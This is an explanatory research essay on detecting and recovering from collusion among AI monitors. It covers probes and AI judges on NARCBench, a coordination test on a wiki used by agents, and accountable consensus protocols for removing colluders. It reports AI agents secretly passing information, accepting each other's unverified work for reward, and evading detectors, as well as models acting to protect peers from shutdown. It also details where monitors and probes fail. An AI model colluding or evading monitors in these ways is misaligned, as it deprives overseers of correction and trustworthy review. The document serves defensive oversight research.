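An operator that rents its monitors from other companies may have only their messages to go on. NARCBench tests AI judges on transcripts of a card game in which two of the four players secretly pass information through their conversation. The judges read 20 collusive games and 20 honest ones:

| Judge | Guidance | Collusive games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
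| Qwen3-32B | None | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of the threat | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description and examples from similar games | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples from the committees | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and examples from similar games | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples from the committees | 11 | 0 |

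Without guidance, Claude flagged every game, collusive or not. It separated collusive games from the rest perfectly when given examples of the same type of collusion, but an operator facing a new tactic would not have such examples. With examples from the committees, which were also used to train the probes, it caught 11 of the 20 collusive games. The best probe method for each model reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on these games.

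### What the probes respond to

In NARCBench, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore do well just by recognising the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* with agents that receive the instructions but refuse to follow them. The NARCBench probe could not tell colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46). They also rebuilt a second published detector, AcMAS, from its description, and it flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

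The researchers then trained a new probe that treated refusers as honest. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instructions and private messages from the text the model read. On a code-review task and with two other models, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Part of the drop may come from showing the probe unfamiliar inputs, but most of the original signal appears to have come from the instructions.

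A probe that responds to a proposal to collude has a serious weakness as evidence for an accusation, because an attacker could use it to frame an honest monitor. If the attacker sends monitor G a proposal to approve a back door, the probe could flag G even if G refuses.

Mohsin and Rahman looked for a signal of the decision to collude by giving agents identical instructions, letting each choose whether to collude, and training another probe on those choices. The next table compares detectors on 1,000 attempts at collusion in committees, at a threshold that flags 1% of 1,900 honest discussions. Every detector had to classify the discussion before the vote.

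| Detector | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on NARCBench | 7% |
| AI judge (Qwen3-14B) | 10% |
| Classifier that counts words | 20% |
| AI judge (Mistral-Small-24B) | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 86% |

The detectors that read text did badly mainly because, in 57% of the attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the bad option before the vote. The best detector Mohsin and Rahman could build from public positions caught 5% of attempts. Detection looks much easier when it is scored after the vote, since a rule that only checks for votes for the bad option reaches an AUROC of 0.990. However, such a rule cannot tell collusion from an honest mistake.

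Monitors could also have a harmful goal trained into their weights, with no instructions for a probe to detect. Mohsin and Rahman trained such a goal into some agents. The probe that had caught 86% of attempts flagged every group containing these agents, but it also flagged 21% of the honest groups in one set and 28% in another. The probe trained on agents' choices flagged no honest groups, but it caught only 14% of the groups containing these agents.

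Probes have not yet been good at detecting collusion that nobody asked for. On the episodes that Shi and colleagues released, Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50, while a classifier that counts words scored 0.89 because the agents openly discussed relaxing the rule. The NARCBench team ran the same game with a Qwen3 model. At least one agent accepted unverified work in 229 of 480 rounds, a looser standard for collusion than requiring both to accept it. Three of the team's five methods did no better than chance on these rounds, and the best scored 0.73.

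The team also had an AI judge read the agents' justifications and private reflections. The judge found reasoning about collusion in only 2 of the 229 rounds. Mohsin and Rahman report that agents discussed collusion openly, but they studied different runs and were describing the messages between agents, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

### A test that could only find collusion

Investigators can also look for collusion in records of when agents acted. In September 2026 the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, described thousands of agents that had used a small German wiki as a message board. The agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI models doing research tasks, posted about 18,000 times in six weeks, partly to share answers. They were not monitors, but *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) used the wiki's public records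 to test statistically for coordination.

The test counts pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours by two different agents. It then shuffles the agents' names among the edits many times and recounts after each shuffle. If the real count is higher than nearly all the shuffled counts, different agents edited the same pages close together more often than chance would explain.

The first version of Murtuza's test would have given a significant result whatever the agents had done. The program selected only pairs by different agents before the test began, so all 2,286,667 pairs in the real data counted as coordination, and shuffling the names could only lower that number. The p-value of about 0.0005 was therefore not evidence of coordination. Murtuza noticed the mistake because the count exactly matched the total number of pairs.

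The corrected test selects pairs of edits without using the agents' names, and leaves out a few pages that almost every agent edited. Of the 27,162 remaining pairs, 24,052 (about 89%) were made by different agents. This share was lower than in the shuffled data (p ≈ 0.001), so the test found that edits by the same agent clustered together and did not find coordination between agents. The edits probably clustered because agents often edited a page several times in one sitting.

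Still, agents did coordinate on the wiki. Murtuza counted 4,320 edits that used words associated with passing on messages. He also warns that the test has limited power to detect moderate coordination. The result shows only that this statistic mostly reflects ordinary editing.

An operator could easily repeat the first mistake with monitors. Suppose the operator notices in past cases that E, F and G often approved bad changes together, then uses the same cases to test whether they agree unusually often. A group of seven contains 35 possible trios, and the operator has picked the one that looked worst. A fair test would use new cases, or compare E, F and G with the worst trio in shuffled data.

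### From shared mistakes to an accusation

Suppose that E, F and G each miss 5% of bad changes. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same change in

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 0.0125% of cases, which is one in 8,000. Now suppose the operator finds that all three miss 2% of bad changes together, 160 times the expected rate. In 1,000 bad changes it would see about 20 joint misses, when even two would be surprising if the monitors were independent.

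The mistakes of monitors E, F and G are connected, but this does not show that they intended anything. For example, 2% of bad changes might contain a type of flaw that all three models overlook, while each model independently misses about 3% of the rest. Each monitor would then miss about 5% of bad changes overall, and all three would miss about 2% together. The rates would be the same if the monitors had instead agreed to approve that 2%. The studies of correlated errors make the innocent explanation quite plausible.

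So the operator turns to a probe. Suppose it catches 86% of collusive cases and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, as the best probe in the last table did, and that monitors collude in one case in 1,000. Out of 100,000 cases:

- 100 are collusive, and the probe flags 86 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the probe flags 999 of them.

Only 86 of the 1,085 flagged cases are collusive, so an accusation based on the flag alone would be right about 8% of the time. An accusation based on the probe trained on agents' choices, which catches 45%, would be right about 4% of the time. Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more colluders. At a threshold that flags 0.1% of honest cases, the probe that caught 86% of attempts still caught 70%, and an accusation would be right about 41% of the time.

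A probe's false alarm rate may also change when an operator moves the probe to a new task. Mohsin and Rahman found that thresholds set to flag 1% of honest cases on one task flagged 2.5% or 4% on another. At a 4% false alarm rate, only about 2% of accusations would be correct.

After a failure, the operator has more reason to suspect collusion. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that E, F and G colluded on a back door they approved, a flag from the probe raises that chance to about 91%. This figure assumes the probe flags only 1% of honest groups that made the same mistake together, a rate these experiments did not measure. If the rate were 20%, a flag would raise the chance of collusion to only about 32%.

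Evidence from many cases can be stronger than one flag. The NARCBench paper describes a running score that starts at 1. After each case, the investigator multiplies it by how much more likely the new evidence is under collusion than under honesty. If the monitors are honest, the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the investigator keeps watching. With the 86% probe, one flag multiplies the score by 86, which isn't enough to reach 100, and each case without a flag multiplies it by about 0.14. The guarantee fails if the investigator has the wrong probabilities for honest monitors, for example because a harmless feature of their instructions sets off the probe every time. The paper leaves testing this method to future work.

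A proof of guilt, such as two conflicting votes that E signed in one round, doesn't depend on such probabilities. Anyone can check it, whereas checking a probe's result requires access to the model's activations and trust in the examples used to train the probe. A flag that is right 8% of the time may still justify running the code in isolation before merging it, but would be a poor reason to remove a monitor permanently.

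## Removing identified monitors and restoring the group

Suppose an investigator has proof that E, F and G signed contradictory statements. The group of seven still cannot resume work, because A has accepted "merge" and C has accepted "hold", and one of them must reverse its decision.

The honest monitors must also agree on whom to remove. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden point out that an accountable protocol guarantees that proofs of guilt exist, but not that honest participants agree on a set of guilty participants. If A has proof against E, F and G while C has proof only against E and F, A would continue in a group of four and C in a group of five. A and C would then count different monitors' votes and could soon reach conflicting decisions again.

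*Recover from Excessive Faults in Partially-Synchronous BFT SMR* (Gong, Camilo and colleagues, 2025) raises two objections to the obvious remedy of returning to the last decision that everyone shared and expelling the culprits. Honest participants may blame different culprits, and the group would lose all its work since that decision.

### A vote without the proven culprits

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden let the monitors vote on both questions, but exclude those proven faulty. For example, a group of 90 monitors might tolerate up to 29 faulty ones but contain 59. A conflict produces proof against at least 30 of the faulty monitors. If 30 are excluded, at most 29 of the remaining 60 are faulty, so honest monitors have a majority.

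An honest majority is enough for agreement if messages arrive within a known time. The procedure therefore assumes that around the time of an attack, and until recovery ends, no message takes longer than a limit called Δ*. This can be much longer than the usual delay, for example an hour instead of a second, and it doesn't slow the group down in normal operation. Honest monitors also forward the messages they receive. Recovery then has five steps:

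1. A monitor that sees conflicting decisions stops work and sends everyone a signed list of the decisions it had accepted.
2. It waits 2Δ* for the other monitors' lists.
3. A leader proposes a set of culprits, whose guilt the others can check, and a record of past decisions from which to restart.
4. The monitors outside that set vote. If more than half approve, they wait another 2Δ* and sign a final vote, unless they find that the leader also sent a different proposal.
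5. Once more than half have signed final votes, the group restarts from the agreed record without the culprits.

If a leader fails to get a proposal through, another takes over after 8Δ*. With a Δ* of ten minutes, recovery takes at most 100 minutes if the first leader is honest, and each faulty leader before the first honest one adds 80 minutes. Leaders serve in random order, so if fewer than two-thirds of the monitors are faulty, the chance that the first ten leaders are all faulty is below 2%.

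An operator should leave these votes to ordinary software that checks the proofs. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight AI models tested sometimes acted to protect another model from being shut down, without being told to.

Another design, *BlueBottle* (2025), has a separate group of guards agree on whom to remove and send the main group proof of their decision. Most of the guards must be honest. If only five of the main group's 11 members are honest, removing three culprits restores an honest majority of five out of eight.

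### How many conflicts colluders can cause

Removing 30 of the 90 monitors leaves 60. The protocol still tolerates anything less than a third, so causing a second conflict takes at least 20 colluders among those 60. The colluders therefore need at least 30 + 20 = 50 members at the start, which is 5/9 of the group. In fractions,

1/3 + (1/3 × 2/3) = 5/9.

If fewer than 5/9 of the monitors are faulty, they can cause one conflict but not two.

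A second conflict exposes at least 20 more colluders and leaves 40 monitors. The guarantee ends at 60 colluders, because removing 30 of them leaves 30 faulty monitors among 60, and the honest ones no longer have a majority in the recovery vote. It therefore doesn't cover a third conflict, which by the same arithmetic would require another 14 colluders, or 64 in total.

| Faulty monitors out of 90 | Most conflicts they can cause |
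|---|---|
| Up to 29 | 0 |
| 30 to 49 | 1 |
| 50 to 59 | 2 |
| 60 or more | No guarantee |

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that no protocol can raise these limits without giving up some of its ability to keep making decisions. Small groups can do slightly better because of rounding. If four of seven monitors collude, a conflict exposes at least three, and the remaining four monitors can tolerate the last colluder. The group therefore has only one conflict, although 4/7 is above the 5/9 limit.

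The limits are higher for a group that tolerates fewer silent members. If a fifth of the members can stall the group, it takes three-fifths to cause a first conflict, and at least four-fifths are needed to cause a second. However, after the first conflict the group is certain to keep making decisions only if fewer than 68% of its original members were faulty.

Even a better recovery procedure could not handle collusion by more than two-thirds of the group of 90. We can split the group as in the proof of the n − 2t limit, into P and Q, with 29 members each, and R, with 32. If R colludes with either P or Q against the other, the colluders can stage a second record and reveal it much later. In both cases, the group ends up with the same two records: "merge" from P and R, and "hold" from Q and R.

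The protocol should preserve "merge" if P is honest and "hold" if Q is honest, but it receives the same messages in both cases. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that colluders can exploit this to make the accepted record switch back and forth, and that no single limit on the number of switches holds for groups of every size. The only way to avoid this is to let the protocol undo decisions of any age. This is true even if every message arrives on time.

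### How far back the group must go

To limit what recovery can undo, a monitor treats a decision as strongly final only after 2Δ* has passed since accepting it with no evidence of a conflict. Suppose A accepts "merge" and forwards the signatures, which reach every honest monitor within Δ*. If C already has evidence of a conflict by then, that evidence reaches A within another Δ*. So if A learns of no conflict within 2Δ*, every honest monitor has accepted "merge" too.

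The new record must be the longest series of decisions that appears in the lists of more than half the remaining monitors. Most of the remaining monitors are honest, and all the honest monitors' lists contain "merge", so the new record includes that decision. Recovery can undo only decisions that were less than 2Δ* old.

If delays have no limit, no waiting period is long enough. For example, the network might separate A and B from C and D for a month, while E, F and G stay in touch with both pairs and lead them to opposite decisions. Each pair then builds on its own decision until they reconnect, when one pair must undo a month of work. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that the age of the decisions a group may have to undo must grow in proportion to Δ*. They leave open whether a wait shorter than 2Δ* could be enough.

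This matters for AI monitors because some of the actions they approve cannot be undone. A company can usually revert a code change, but it may be unable to recover a payment and cannot unsend an e-mail. It would be sensible to delay irreversible actions until their approval is strongly final, which takes two hours if Δ* is one hour.

Gong and colleagues avoid the delay limit by having participants choose between conflicting records without a vote. Each honest participant prefers a record whose disputed part includes a decision with especially strong support. If that doesn't settle the choice, the participant prefers the record that names more culprits, and then uses a fixed tie-breaker. The participants eventually settle on the same record and expel the same culprits, as long as fewer than two-thirds of the group are faulty. But the method can undo decisions of any age, and Gong and colleagues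 assume that the colluders want to cause conflicts and will not stall the group.

A test of the method used a version of HotStuff with 19 participants, 12 of them faulty. Before recovery, two honest participants had average delays of about seven and eight seconds. After two recoveries, both averages were below 0.8 seconds. With no faults, the added code increased delays by about 13% in a group of seven and 9% in a group of 30.

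### Removal by a trusted operator

A company that runs all seven monitors can stop accepting signatures from E, F and G. It doesn't need a vote, so it can do this even if six of the seven are faulty. It can also suspend a monitor on suspicion and bring in replacements, whereas the automatic procedure removes only monitors proven faulty and leaves a smaller group.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden automate recovery because removing participants and undoing decisions on a blockchain can cost people a lot of money, and there may be no outsider whose ruling everyone would accept. Companies that share a group of monitors could be in the same position.

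Even a trusted operator may not know which decisions to keep. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Sridhar, Zindros and Tse, 2023) considers participants that freeze as soon as they see a conflict. Suppose monitor A froze after ten decisions and monitor C after eight. The group should keep all ten, but a colluder can present a different ninth and tenth, and neither C nor a human shown both versions can tell which is genuine.

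Their solution has to be in place before the attack. Participants bookmark a decision after one waiting period without a conflict, and treat it as confirmed only after a second. Every honest voting member will then have bookmarked anything that an honest participant has confirmed. Once an outside authority has restored an honest majority, the voting members can recover the right record by comparing bookmarks. If messages arrive within a known time, the solution prevents conflicting confirmed decisions even when 99% of the voting members are faulty, although the group may do no work until the authority steps in. A company whose gateway carries out every approved action has an easier solution, because the gateway's log records what was done.

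Some blockchains also fine the culprits by destroying money they deposited when they joined, which is called slashing. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) explain that honest participants must receive proof of guilt before the culprits withdraw their deposits, and must then agree on the state of the system after the fine. If delays have no limit and colluders hold at least a third of the deposits, no protocol can guarantee this, because the colluders may withdraw their money before anyone notices the conflict. With a known limit on delays, slashing can work as long as colluders hold less than two-thirds of the deposits. Their protocol adds a third round of voting to Tendermint's two, so that honest participants get the proof in time.

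Because AI monitors have no money to lose, companies that share a group of monitors could require each supplier to leave a deposit, held for longer than the slowest investigation could take. The risk of a fine taken from the deposit might make suppliers more careful, but it would not change a model that already colludes.

### When the remaining agents keep colluding

The recovery bounds count every monitor that is ever faulty, including any that become faulty after the restart. Removing E, F and G leaves A, B, C and D, which can tolerate one faulty monitor. If D is a colluder that nobody could convict, the group is still safe. But if A later starts to collude, two of the four are faulty and another conflict is possible.

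Cahyono tested whether collusion between AI agents continues after attempts to stop it, using the pairs described earlier, which earned rewards by accepting each other's work without the complete log that the rules required. For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 histories just after a pair had accepted each other's work for the second time, then resumed each history with one thing changed. The study included 1,325 runs. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next four or five episodes.

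| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
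| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Stopping the reward did little to end the collusion, even when the agents knew the reward had stopped. Replacing one agent after that seems to have worked, but only because the newcomer always refused to accept unverified work. The remaining colluder still accepted the newcomer's unverified work in most of its verdicts (73% for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini). Telling the GPT-6-Luna colluder that it had a new partner made no difference.

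While the reward continued, newcomers learned to accept too. Within five episodes, collusion had formed again in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. When both agents started afresh, it formed in only 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs. DeepSeek pairs colluded again in every run in both conditions. Collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from a different model.

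Collusion depended on what the agents remembered. For each of the three models, Cahyono tried deleting only the past messages, only the private reflections or only the reasons for past verdicts. Collusion continued in eight of the nine cases and ended only when GPT-6-Luna lost its past messages. In a small trial with GPT-6-Luna, agents that remembered only their last five episodes gradually stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

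The most reliable remedy was to remove the cause of the collusion. In the test with planted faults described earlier, colluding agents resumed checking as soon as the complete log could get through.

These results come mainly from one game, and only from pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. In a smaller trial with database searches, telling GPT-6-Luna agents that the reward had ended nearly stopped the collusion. The agents were also skipping a check they could not carry out, so a monitor that deliberately approves back doors might respond differently. Still, an operator that removes E, F and G should not assume that A, B, C and D will behave as the theory requires. Before restarting the group, it should look for whatever rewarded the collusion and consider wiping the remaining monitors' memories.

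### Monitors that share weights

Cahyono did not test models trained to collude, so applying these results to monitors that share weights is an inference. In those experiments, a fresh copy of a colluding model began by following the rule. The colluding behaviour was therefore in the agents' memories, and an operator could reasonably replace a convicted monitor with a fresh copy of the same model if the operator had also removed the cause of the collusion.

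If the tendency to collude is in the weights, a fresh copy will have it too, so the operator can run one on the disputed cases. If the copy also approves the back door, the convicted monitor's memory is not needed to explain its approval, and every monitor with those weights is suspect. If the copy rejects the back door, the memory may be the cause, but the weights could still lead to collusion in response to a signal that was missing from the test.

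Shared weights also affect how many monitors may need to be removed. Suppose 55 of 90 monitors run the same model, and all 55 collude because of their training. The first conflict may produce proof against only 30 of them. The automatic procedure then removes those 30, leaving 25 colluders among 60 monitors. That is more than a third, so they can cause a second conflict. A trusted operator that knows which monitors share the model can remove all 55 after the first conflict and continue with 35 honest ones. But it would have no proof against 25 of the monitors it removed, and those 25 might have been honest if the first 30 had colluded because of something in their memories rather than their training.
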